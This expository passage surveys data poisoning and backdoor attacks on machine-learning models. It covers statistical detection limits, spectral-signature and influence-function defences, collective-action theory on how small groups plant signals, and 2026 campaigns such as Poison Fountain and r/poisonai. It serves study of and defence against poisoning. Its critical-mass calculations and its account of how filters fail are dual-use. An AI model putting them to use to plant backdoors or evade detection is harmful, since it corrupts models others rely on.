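Above this detection boundary, the false-alarm and miss rates of the best test both fall to zero as n grows. Below it, no test does substantially better than guessing. In the running example, n is 10⁶ and α is 10⁻⁴, so β is 2/3 and r must exceed 1/6. The shift must therefore exceed √(2 × 1/6 × 13.8), or about 2.1 standard deviations.

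Identifying the altered records is harder. In *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences*, Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021) measure total error as the fraction of flagged records that are honest plus the fraction of altered records that go unflagged. For s altered records among n, the boundary is a shift of √(2 ln(n/s)), or about 4.3 for 100 altered records in a million. If the altered records lie b beyond the boundary, the lowest total error that any method can guarantee approaches 1 − Φ(b) as the dataset grows. At the boundary, this limit is one half, almost all of it from missed records. To miss only 5 percent of the altered records, the platform needs them to be shifted by about 5.9.

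Flagging more records doesn't help much. If the altered group lies at 4.3, a cut-off of 4.3 flags 50 altered records and about 9 unaltered ones. Lowering the cut-off to 3.5 flags 79 altered records, but also about 233 unaltered ones.

The two boundaries respond very differently to the size of the group:

| Altered records in a million | Detectable above (standard deviations) | Identifiable above (standard deviations) |
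|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.7 |

Adding records to a coordinated group makes the group much easier to detect, but each record remains almost as hard to identify. The detection boundary reaches zero at √n records, which is also the number needed to move the median by a full standard error.

### What a million records allow

These boundaries apply in the limit as datasets grow, and Donoho and Jin warn that detection close to the boundary can require an enormous number of records. A million records are not enough at a shift of 2.1. The table below shows how many of the 100 altered records would lie above 4.3. About 8.5 unaltered records, give or take 3, would also lie above that value.

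| Shift of the altered records | Altered records above 4.3 | Excess, in standard deviations of the honest count |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 3.5 | 21 | 7.3 |
| 4.3 | 50 | 17 |
| 5.9 | 95 | 32 |

At a shift of 2.1, the group is undetectable. At 3, the excess is close to the level that higher criticism exceeds by chance in 5 percent of honest datasets, so a platform might suspect that a group exists. At 3.5, the platform can be practically certain of it, but its list of about 30 suspects would include 9 honest records and miss 79 members of the group. A larger group can be detected at a smaller shift. When Donoho and Jin simulated a million records with 1,000 altered ones at a shift of about 2, higher criticism clearly separated the altered datasets from the honest ones.

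This argument is strong for a platform that relies on averages. A group of 100 that limits its shift to 3 standard deviations to avoid notice raises the mean by only 0.0003 standard deviations, less than a third of the mean's standard error. To do more damage, the group must use a larger shift, which the platform can detect. If the shift is larger still, the platform can also identify the group's members.

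The argument depends on knowing how many honest records should lie in the tail. A normal distribution puts about 9 in a million above 4.3. If data-entry errors put another 10 there, the tail count rises by about as much as it would with 100 altered records shifted by 3. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin ran higher criticism on a study of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients and got a score of 6.1. Under the normal model, chance would produce a score that high about 5 times in 100,000. When they shuffled the real measurements to remove any genuine effect, it happened about once in 100, or 200 times as often. Genes aren't user records, but the result shows that the normal model can greatly overstate the evidence.

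### Spectral signatures

The platform must also choose what to measure. A group may place a signal, meaning a rare pattern, in its records so that the model associates the pattern with an output the group has chosen, rather than try to shift an average. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The model behaves normally on other inputs, and the altered records may look normal by any measure the platform thought of in advance.

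Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed letting the trained model supply the measurement. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, on which it bases its answer. If the signal reliably predicts the label that the group has attached to it, training should strengthen the features that respond to the signal. Records that differ by a single pixel may then lie far apart in the features. The method works as follows:

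1. Train a network on all the data, including any altered records.
2. Take the records with one label, and collect their features from one of the network's last layers.
3. Subtract the average of these features from each record's features.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most. As in the filtering algorithm for averages, this is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
5. Score each record by the square of its component in that direction.
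6. Remove the records with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of altered records that the platform considers possible.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network on what remains.

The name comes from the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the set of its eigenvalues. Step 6 removes a fixed number of records from each label whether or not a group exists, so the method attempts identification but not detection. A platform that allows for 250 altered images in each of ten classes will discard 3,750 images even if nobody has altered any.

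Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which the top direction separates the two populations. Let Δ be the distance between the average features of honest and altered records with the same label, and let σ² be the most that either population varies in any direction. Mixing the populations adds α(1 − α)Δ² to the variance along the line between their averages, where α is the group's share of the records with that label. If this addition is large compared with σ², the top direction must roughly follow that line. It is large enough if

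Δ² ≥ 6σ²/α

Some cut-off along the top direction then has less than a fraction α of the honest records beyond it and less than a fraction α of the altered records short of it. The number 6 applies to complete distributions and becomes 10 for a finite sample. The sample must contain on the order of d ln(n)/α records, where d is the number of features.

| Group's share of the label | Distance required (complete distribution) | Distance required (finite sample) |
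|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10σ |
| 0.01% | 245σ | 316σ |

At 0.01 percent, 100 features would require about 14 million records, before any constant factor. The required distance is also far greater than the 4.3 standard deviations needed to single out records in a sparse mixture. This is because the platform must now find the direction of the shift, which it knew in the sparse mixture, and because it knows only a limit on the variance of honest data rather than the exact distribution. That limit allows a few honest records to lie extremely far out. The distance condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work at shorter distances.

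Detection depends on the group's share of a label, which can be much larger than its share of the whole dataset. If the million records are split equally among 1,000 labels and all the group's records are under one of them, the group makes up about 10 percent of that label. If there are only two labels, it makes up 0.02 percent of one, and the required distance is 173σ. The group is therefore easier to find when it is concentrated under a rare label.

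Tran and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten classes of 5,000. They added 250 or 500 images, equal to 5 or 10 percent of the target class, each with a small mark and a false label. In 16 main experiments, the trained networks gave the false label to between 74 and 99.9 percent of marked test images. The filter removed every altered image in 9 of the 16 experiments, and in the worst case left 57 of 250. After retraining, the networks gave the false label to at most 8.3 percent of marked images. In the experiment with the 8.3 percent rate, a network trained on clean data made the same mistake 8 percent of the time.

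The calculation needed the learned features and failed on raw pixels. Other robust methods also failed, including Sever, which looks for unusual gradients. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into a single pet class to test whether more variety among the unaltered images would hide the altered ones. The filter still left at most 6 altered images in any run.

### Adjusting for ordinary variation

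Greater variety among honest records can still defeat the method if it lies in a different direction from the altered records. Suppose honest features have a variance of 25 in one direction, perhaps because some photographs are much brighter than others, and a variance of 1 in every other direction. A group that controls 1 percent of the records with a given label places them 20 units away in one of those other directions. This adds about 0.01 × 20² = 4 to the variance there, for a total of about 5. Brightness is still the direction of greatest variance, so the filter removes the brightest and darkest photographs and keeps the group's records.

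To deal with this, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, robustly estimated the average and covariance of the honest features, then rescaled the features so that honest records vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. In the example, whitening reduces the brightness variance to 1 and leaves the variance along the group's direction at 5, so that direction now comes first. Several robust filters assume equal variation from the start, as *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) notes. Hayase and colleagues reported that their method completely removed the backdoor whenever one of the standard benchmark attacks had succeeded, even where earlier filters could not find the altered records.

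A group may also spread its effect over several directions, so the top direction contains only part of the evidence. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) introduced a score that penalises records for causing unusual variance in any direction. Filters also have to work when altered records are scarce, because a small share can be enough for a group's attack to succeed. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process computer code, every attack succeeded every time, even with only 1 percent of the data altered.

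### Later tests of these filters

The early results came from experiments with one kind of alteration at a time. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, put seven kinds into CIFAR-10 at once, affecting about 8 percent of the images. Spectral signatures did best of the six existing defences tested, but three of the seven alterations still worked almost perfectly. Spectral signatures failed on a dataset of traffic signs. Testing several alterations together is probably more realistic, because a large platform may well face several groups at once.

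Alex and colleagues then built a filter that tracks how quickly the model learns each record. Some kinds of altered record are unusually easy to learn and others unusually hard, so the filter compares every record with 250 that the platform has verified as clean and discards the 40 percent that differ most from them. With this filter, the alterations had an average success rate of 8 percent on the photographs and 10 percent on the traffic signs, compared with 64 and 84 percent under the other defences. When the group is small, however, the platform loses many honest records for each altered one it removes. Discarding 40 percent of a million records to remove 100 means losing about 4,000 honest records for each altered one.

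Results in other settings have been worse. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on three code models whose altered training records contained no explicit signal. It reported F1 scores, which combine the fraction of flagged records that are altered with the fraction of altered records that are flagged, and equal 1 for a perfect filter. The best score was 0.34, with 20 percent of the data altered. Flagging every record would have scored 0.33.

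In September 2026, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reported that spectral signatures failed on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the method first succeeded. With 10 percent of the data altered, a random altered image had a higher spectral score than a random unaltered one only 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second method, activation clustering, which divides the features for each label into two clusters and treats one as suspect, caught none of the altered images.

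The results may differ from those of 2018 partly because the two experiments measured the share of altered images differently. Tran and colleagues altered up to 10 percent of one class. Ten percent of all CIFAR-10 training images is 5,000, as many as a whole class contains. If all 5,000 received the same label, they would be about half of the images with that label, and an outlier filter would have no clear majority to compare them with.

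According to *SAGE* (2026), such filters also tend to discard large amounts of clean data because they have no verified examples to compare records with. Defences that use verified examples typically need 100 to 1,000 of them, though one uses a fifth of the training data by default. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that fraction shrinks towards 0.5%. *SAGE* proposes using both known altered records and known clean ones, since investigations of past incidents produce both. This would help a platform most when a new group resembles an earlier one.

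None of these tests involved a share as small as 0.01 percent, and the record is weaker against determined opponents. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that filters that look for outliers in learned features have failed against opponents who knew which filter they faced. The trace that spectral methods look for is common, but a group can succeed without leaving it.

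### Tracing an output back to its records

A platform can also start from the model's behaviour. If a review filter approves an obviously fake review, the most direct way to find which training records caused the error is to retrain the model without each record in turn and see whether the output changes. With a million records, that takes a million training runs.

Influence functions give an estimate without retraining. To trace an output, the platform combines each record's influence on the fitted parameters with the output's own sensitivity to them:

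estimated effect of removing record i = ∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the record's gradient, H is a matrix describing how sharply the total loss curves around the fitted parameters, and ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. The platform calculates the product of ∇f and H⁻¹ once, multiplies it by each record's gradient, and sorts the results.

The estimate for a group is simply the sum of the estimates for its members. That can be badly wrong for records that all teach the model the same thing. Imagine a model in which one parameter, θ, sets how strongly the signal produces the group's chosen output. Only the group's k records contain the signal, and each pulls θ towards 1. Training also includes the usual penalty on large parameters, with strength λ, so it minimises

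k(1 − θ)²/2 + λθ²/2

and ends at θ = k/(k + λ). With k = 100 and λ = 10, θ is 0.909. Removing one record lowers it to 99/109, a drop of only 0.0008, because the other 99 still teach the same association. The influence function gives almost the same figure, and the sum over all 100 records is about 0.083. Removing the whole group lowers θ to zero, a drop of 0.909, which is 11 times the estimate. The estimate goes wrong because it keeps H fixed, although removing the group also removes most of the curvature that held θ in place.

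In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues measured how much this matters on real data. They trained logistic regressions, a simple kind of classifier, on five datasets of between 1,800 and 55,000 records. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the records. Some groups consisted of records with similar features or gradients, and others of records with an especially large influence on one test case. They then retrained the model without each group in turn and compared the actual change with the estimate.

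The estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. A platform could therefore rank candidate groups by their estimates, remove the top one and retrain once to check. Koh and colleagues also totalled the estimates by contributor in a language dataset of nearly 400,000 records. A contributor's influence was unrelated to how many examples they had written, so counting submissions would not have identified the most influential contributors.

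Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples showing that the good ranking isn't guaranteed, and their smallest groups had 25 times the share of the group in the running example. Logistic regression also has a single best set of parameters, which a neural network generally lacks. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that even the random seed used in training can significantly change a record's influence on a network, and that calculating one record's exact effect can be computationally intractable in the worst case. Current methods rely on simplifying assumptions, and accuracy figures for logistic regression don't automatically apply to a large neural network.

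Some methods avoid the formula by training many models on random subsets of the data and comparing the models trained with a record to those trained without it. This can take a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues, for example, trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the effect of one artificial mark. These methods also can't easily measure the effect of removing a whole group. A random half of the data contains about 50 of the group's 100 records, give or take 5, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 10³⁰. The comparison therefore only shows what happens when the group is slightly larger or smaller.

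A platform that already suspects a group of records can retrain without it. Finding the group is harder, and influence estimates tend to understate the importance of each record when all the records in the group reinforce the same association. Tracing also has to start from a suspect output. If the model produces such outputs only for inputs that contain the signal, the platform may not see one until somebody submits such an input.

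## The case that a small group can steer a model

A signal that appears in hardly any ordinary input may escape a platform's notice. It is also easy to plant, because few honest records contradict the label a group attaches to it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theory of how large a group must be to succeed.

They write mainly about gig workers, whose ranking and access to jobs depend on a platform's algorithms. They call a coordinated group a collective and describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, the members legitimately pursue their own interests by sharing and coordinating data, and the conflict arises because the platform's objectives differ from theirs. In one example, social media users share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the ranking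 algorithm doesn't promote the originals. They acknowledge that their work overlaps technically with research on data poisoning, which treats altered data as an attack.

### Planting a signal

The platform sees the mixture from the contamination model, (1 − α)F + αH. Each record now has an input, such as a résumé, and a label, such as a skill. Robust statisticians let H be anything, but Hardt and colleagues assume that the group's members are a random sample of users who all apply one agreed rule to their ordinary records. H therefore resembles F apart from the agreed change.

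To plant a signal, members add it to their inputs and give those records a chosen label. Success, written S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives the chosen label to an ordinary input once somebody has added the signal to it. The smallest share that reaches a stated level of success is the critical mass. Three quantities determine it:

- ξ measures the signal's rarity. It is the fraction of honest data that already carries the signal.
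- Δ is the gap between labels. Among honest inputs with the signal, it is the largest lead in probability that any other label has over the chosen one.
- ε measures how far the model is from an optimal classifier, which gives every input its most probable label.

The guarantee is

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α)Δξ − ε/(1 − ε)

The first penalty comes from a contest between the group and everyone else. Take ε = 0 and consider one particular input x that carries the signal. The group supplies a weight of αH(x), all of it for the chosen label. Honest records supply (1 − α)F(x), and among them the strongest rival label leads by at most Δ. The group therefore wins at x if

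αH(x) > (1 − α)ΔF(x)

The group can lose only where the ratio F(x)/H(x) is at least α/((1 − α)Δ). That ratio averages at most ξ over the group's records. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average ξ is at least c with probability at most ξ/c, so the group loses on at most a fraction ((1 − α)/α)Δξ of inputs.

Suppose that 10 honest records in a million carry the signal, so that ξ = 0.00001, and that all ten have some other label, so that Δ = 1. For 90 percent success against an optimal classifier, the group needs a share of

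α = Δξ/(1 − 0.9 + Δξ) = 0.00001/0.10001

The group's share of the whole training set is about 0.0001, or 100 records in a million. Its local share is 100 of the 110 records that carry the signal, or 91 percent. The group influences the model only on inputs with the signal, so the result is compatible with the caps that robust statistics places on averages.

The critical mass depends heavily on rarity:

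| Honest records with the signal, per million | Altered records for 90% success, Δ = 1 | Altered records for 90% success, Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 91,000 | 19,600 |

The second penalty depends on ε. Hardt and colleagues call a classifier ε-optimal if it is optimal for some distribution within ε of the training data, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε. By their formula, ε = 0.05 raises the critical mass in the example from 100 records to about 211. But records with the signal make up only 0.00011 of the data, so a distribution within 0.05 of it could leave them out, and a classifier that is optimal for that distribution might never learn the signal. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying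 the limit to each input separately. Δ then becomes (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε), and the group needs about 122 records. Small groups can therefore rely on the theory only if the model fits rare inputs nearly as well as common ones.

### Fixed labels and other goals

Members often can't choose their labels. A freelancer can edit a résumé, for example, but the platform may decide which skills to attach to it. In that case only the members whose records already have the chosen label add the signal, and the others leave theirs alone. Let p be the lowest probability that the chosen label has for any input in honest data. The guarantee becomes

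S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα))ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

With ξ = 0.00001 and ε = 0, a group needs 100 members per million for 90 percent success if p is one half, 900 if p is one tenth and 9,900 if p is one hundredth. Fixed labels therefore make it much harder for a group to get an improbable label.

A group may also want the model to ignore something, such as the length of a video or a sensitive personal characteristic. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Members keep their inputs but change each label to the one that would be most likely without the unwanted information. The difficulty depends on τ, the average amount by which that information changes the probability of a label:

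S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α)τ − ε/(1 − ε)

Even if τ is only 0.001, the group needs about 2 percent of the data, or 20,000 records in a million, for 90 percent success. Erasing affects the model's answers on ordinary inputs, where the group competes with everyone else, so the group can't rely on rare inputs.

Steering the entire model is harder still. For a model whose loss has a single minimum, a group can move the parameters to a target θ* if its gradients there cancel everyone else's. This requires the average gradient of the honest data at θ* to be at most α/(1 − α) times the size of the group's average gradient, where α is the group's share of the records. For 100 records in a million, that ratio is about one ten-thousandth. The group can therefore reach only models that are already almost optimal for the honest data, unless its own gradients are very large, which gradient clipping prevents.

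Hardt and colleagues also ask why anyone would join. Suppose that full success is worth 1 to each user, that taking part costs 0.2, and that users who stay out still get 60 percent of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if S(α) exceeds 0.2/(1 − 0.6), or one half. In the example with ten honest records, the guarantee reaches that level at 20 members, and from then on everyone has a reason to join. Until then, someone has to persuade or pay the first members.

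### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 freelancers' résumés from a gig platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten computing skills each person had, and kept the rest for testing. The group controlled a random selection of the training résumés and inserted an otherwise unused formatting symbol into their text at regular intervals. After training, the researchers added the symbol to every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted the group's chosen skill. They repeated this in more than 2,000 training runs, varying the group's size and the amount of training.

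When the group could change both text and labels, it achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than 100 résumés. That is the same number as in the running example, but about 40 times the share of the data, because the dataset was much smaller.

With fixed labels, the group needed to alter about a tenth of the résumés that had the chosen skill. For the rarest of the three skills tested, this was about 1 percent of the dataset, or a few hundred résumés, and for the most common it was about 5 percent, or 1,250. Even then, the group could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but couldn't reliably make it the top one. The theory's explanation is that p was low, and a further test supported this. When the experimenters randomised some of the training labels, which raises p, success at controlling the top prediction rose dramatically.

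Two other findings fit the theory. The spacing of the symbol made little difference, since the symbol was equally rare however often it appeared in a résumé. Longer training raised the group's success, as expected if a better-fitted model is closer to optimal. The platform in these experiments trained its model in the standard way and did not filter the data, so the results apply to an undefended model.

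### What a group can calculate in advance

A real group doesn't know ξ or Δ, and its members may be taking a risk by altering their data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, therefore derived guarantees that a group can compute beforehand from its members' original records. They treat these records as a random sample of the population and allow a margin for error in each estimate. For a sample of n records the margin is

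R(n) = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error.

A signal usually comes in several versions. In their simulation each record describes a car, and the group campaigns against certain SUVs. The signal fixes every feature of the car except the country of manufacture, so each country is a separate version. If the group has n of the N records, it can be confident of winning a version when

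(n/N)(h − 2R(n)) − ((N − n)/N)(D + 2R(n) + 2R(N − n)) − ε/(1 − ε) > 0

Here h is the fraction of the group's altered records that carry that version, and D is the estimated lead of the strongest rival label, as a fraction of all honest records. Resistance differs between versions, and the group wins each one outright once the group's share is large enough, so success rises in steps. If the signal has only one version and 10 honest records oppose it, 11 altered records outvote them and success jumps from zero to 100 percent. Markov's inequality smooths out such jumps, so the 2023 formula guarantees only 9 percent success at that point.

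The guarantee requires a large group, even under favorable assumptions. Suppose that no honest record carries the signal, the signal has one version, the classifier is optimal, and the group accepts a 5 percent chance of error in each estimate. In a dataset of a million records, the inequality then holds only for groups of about 20,000 or more. A group of 100 gets no guarantee, because 100 records are far too few to show that a pattern is as rare as 10 in a million. Gauthier and colleagues note that their error margin is loose for rare events and that sharper ones exist.

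In the simulation with a million cars, the formula guaranteed that the group could attach the label "Poor" once it had about 10 percent of the records, but in practice just under 5 percent was enough. A second goal, which Gauthier and colleagues call unplanting, was to stop the model from rating these cars "Excellent". The group used 2,000 members' records to work out which other label was easiest to promote for each version. The formula again required about 10 percent, and about 3 percent was enough in practice. Both figures are far higher than in the résumé experiment, where less than 0.5 percent was enough when the group could change labels. The cars already appeared in honest records, mostly with the label "Excellent", so the group had to counteract the effect of those records.

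Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more exposed, because a group with the same share of a larger platform has more members and can estimate better. Under the same favourable assumptions as before, the share a group needs for a guarantee falls from about 2 percent of a million records to about 0.4 percent of 100 million, although the number of members rises from 20,000 to about 410,000. When a group plants a signal, better estimates make it more certain of the outcome but not more powerful, since its members do the same thing whatever they estimate. Unplanting and erasing depend on choosing good labels, so better estimates can also increase the group's influence.

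All these results assume that members resemble other users before they alter anything. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a group opposed to SUVs probably has few records of SUVs.

### Mistakes and rival groups

The theory so far also assumes that every member follows the plan. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, treat members who get it wrong as a second group with its own distribution. Suppose that 80 of the 100 members follow the plan, while the other 20 add the right signal but give their records the same wrong label. Ten honest records also oppose the group. With an optimal classifier, guaranteed success falls from 90 percent to

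1 − 20/80 − 10/80 = 62.5 percent

Karan and colleagues then repeated the résumé experiment with 20,000 training résumés and had some members use the wrong symbol, put it in the wrong places or choose random labels. When the group controlled 0.5 percent of the résumés, mistakes in both text and labels cut its success from nearly 100 percent to under 60 percent. Mistakes in the text alone reduced success much less.

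A careful small group can therefore do better than a careless large one. A group with 0.25 percent of the data and a 10 percent error rate outperformed a group with 0.5 percent and a 40 percent error rate. The smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and the larger one about 60, so the larger group's 40 faulty résumés must have reduced its effect.

Separate groups can interfere with one another. Karan and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, two groups were both much less successful when they used the same signal for different labels. In one case both groups failed even though they used different symbols, possibly because the model treated the symbols as similar.

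Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the computable guarantees to any number of groups. Imagine ten groups with ten records each, and ten honest records that oppose each signal. Leaving aside errors of estimation, there are three outcomes:

| What the ten groups do | Contest for each signal | Result |
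|---|---|---|
| Same signal, same label | 100 against 10 | The groups succeed as if they were one |
| Different signals | 10 against 10 | No group has a majority |
| Same signal, different labels | 10 against at least 10 | The groups block one another |

Battiloro and colleagues also calculated the guaranteed success of four groups that together held 40 percent of a dataset of 500,000 records. When the groups were of similar size, the average was 0.97 if they wanted the same label and close to zero if they wanted different ones.

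They then checked the guarantees against classifiers trained on simulated data and on US census data, with two groups that held 30 percent of the records between them. Models built from decision trees met or exceeded the guarantee in all 60 tests. Logistic regression fell short in 2 of 60, both on simulated data that a linear model couldn't fit well. About 30 percent of the guarantees were too weak to ensure any success, even for groups this large. The tests support the formulas but provide little evidence about groups with 0.01 percent of the data.

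### Promoting a song

In the résumé experiment, the group benefits only when someone adds the signal to a new input. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies a group that wants to change what the model does for everyone else. The group consists of fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song, and the only change each fan may make is to add that song to one playlist.

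Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, and trained it on 980,000 of the million playlists in a public Spotify dataset. The model predicts which songs should follow those already in a playlist. They measured the song's amplification, the fraction of other people's playlists for which the model recommends it divided by the group's share of the training playlists. An amplification of 1 means that the song's exposure is proportional to the group's size.

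The model recommends only its highest-ranked songs, so a song that just misses the list is not recommended at all. If only a few fans take part and each puts the song wherever they like, it may not have enough support in any one context to make a list. They do better if they all place the song where it has little competition. Nearly half of the tracks in the dataset appear only once, so a song that follows a rare track may be the strongest candidate in that context. The table compares placement after the rarest track in each playlist with placement at random or in a fixed position. The last column multiplies the group's share by the amplification in the second column.

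| Group's share of playlists | Amplification, after rare tracks | Amplification, random position | Amplification, fixed position | Other people's playlists reached, after rare tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 | at most 0.02 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 | at most 0.07 | 2.1% |

Amplification peaked at about 25, when the group had 0.025 percent of the playlists, or about 245. Groups with as few as 60 playlists also gained disproportionate exposure. At its peak, the song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. But the results varied considerably between runs, and even at the peak the model recommended the song for well under 1 percent of playlists.

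Larger groups did better with a different method, placing the song just before popular tracks. This method began to work when the group's share was about 0.1 percent. At 2 percent, it reached an amplification of 10, compared with 1.8 for a typical song.

To find rare tracks, the fans need to know how often each track occurs in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used public streaming counts from 2024 instead, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. Using these counts, a group with 1 percent of the playlists achieved over 85 percent of the amplification possible with perfect information, and a group with 0.1 percent achieved about half.

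The campaign did little harm to others. Recommendation quality barely changed, and the song displaced songs by artists of all levels of popularity. A platform that monitors only overall quality would therefore have little reason to investigate. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner present the method as a way for lesser-known artists to gain exposure, but warn that one person with many playlists, or an already famous artist, could use it too.

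### Campaigns in 2026

Outside the laboratory, two campaigns in 2026 openly targeted AI systems. In January, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to faulty data in their pages, so that AI companies' web crawlers would collect it as training data. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers, who reportedly work for major US AI companies, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it.

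Landymore reported no measured effect on any trained model, and wrote that it was unclear how many site owners would take part or how easily companies could filter out the data. The theory of planted signals also gives little reason to expect the effort to work. The organisers want to make models worse in general, so their faulty code has to compete with all the other code in the training data, without the advantage that a rare signal would have.

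The other campaign has had a visible effect, but it hasn't been shown to affect training. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group, write false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its best-known story was that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed an AI-generated summary repeating the claim when users asked whether Trump was dead. The members wanted to draw attention to problems with AI, according to Schurter's *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (2026).

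An AI search tool typically finds current web pages when a user asks a question and has a model summarise them, so its answers can change without any change to the model. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, described the error on June 25, less than three weeks after the invented death, and attributed it partly to the AI's poor handling of information from several sources. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. One of these models is much more likely to have summarised the Reddit posts than to have already been trained on them. Neither Dellinger nor AdNews reported any test of whether the posts had altered a trained model.

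The distinction affects the remedy. A search company can correct an answer by excluding a few pages, and DuckDuckGo's error appears to have disappeared by August. A developer whose model had learned the story in training would have to retrain or repair the model. Still, the campaign may have worked for much the same reason that a planted signal does, since few other pages would have discussed Trump's supposed death from rabies.

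The subreddit r/poisonai can be found without statistics because it operates in public under a name that makes its purpose clear. Reddit told AdNews that it uses AI to detect "subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior", but that it had taken no action against the group because the posts are clearly satire.

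## The case that altered data cannot be identified without assumptions

Unlike r/poisonai, most coordinated groups don't operate in public. The platform then has only the records, which may have an innocent explanation.

Suppose that 100 of the platform's million records are one-star reviews of a sunscreen that complain of a rash. The reviewers may have agreed to write them, or they may never have met and all have the same rare allergy. If both groups would produce the same kinds of reviews equally often, the platform's data have the same distribution in both cases. Any calculation on the data is then equally likely to raise an alarm in either case, and if the reviewers never met, everyone listed as a suspect is listed wrongly.

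### The total variation bound

Statisticians measure how far two distributions differ by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Let P be the distribution of the whole dataset when nobody has coordinated, and Q its distribution when a group has. A test is a set A of possible datasets for which the platform raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), its miss rate is 1 − Q(A), and the two add up to

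P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

In the sunscreen example the distance is 0, so the error rates sum to at least 1. A platform can get a sum of 1 without looking at the data, by tossing a coin or by always raising an alarm.

The two worlds don't have to match exactly. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, apply the bound to a group with a share α of n independent records. Mixing in the altered records moves the distribution of a single record by α·TV(F, H), and taking n records multiplies this by at most n. So

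false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − nα·TV(F, H)

In the running example, nα is 100. If the distance between altered and ordinary records is 0.001, the error rates sum to at least 0.9, even for a platform that knows both distributions exactly.

The bound is uninformative once the distance exceeds 0.01, but detection may still be impossible. In the sparse mixture described earlier, altered records shifted by 2.1 standard deviations are at a distance of about 0.71 from honest ones, yet 100 of them cannot be detected among a million records.

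### Why the data don't determine α

The contamination model allows many descriptions of the same data. If the records follow a distribution P, one description is that α = 0 and F = P, so nobody coordinated. Another is that α = 0.3 and F = H = P. Unless the platform restricts the base distribution F, the data are compatible with a group of any size.

Knowing F exactly removes only part of the ambiguity. If a group with share α and distribution H explains the data, so does a larger group with share α + δ and distribution

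H′ = (αH + δF)/(α + δ)

The larger group has extra members who submit ordinary records. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the general form of this construction. The data can therefore establish a group's minimum size when F is known, but cannot rule out a larger group.

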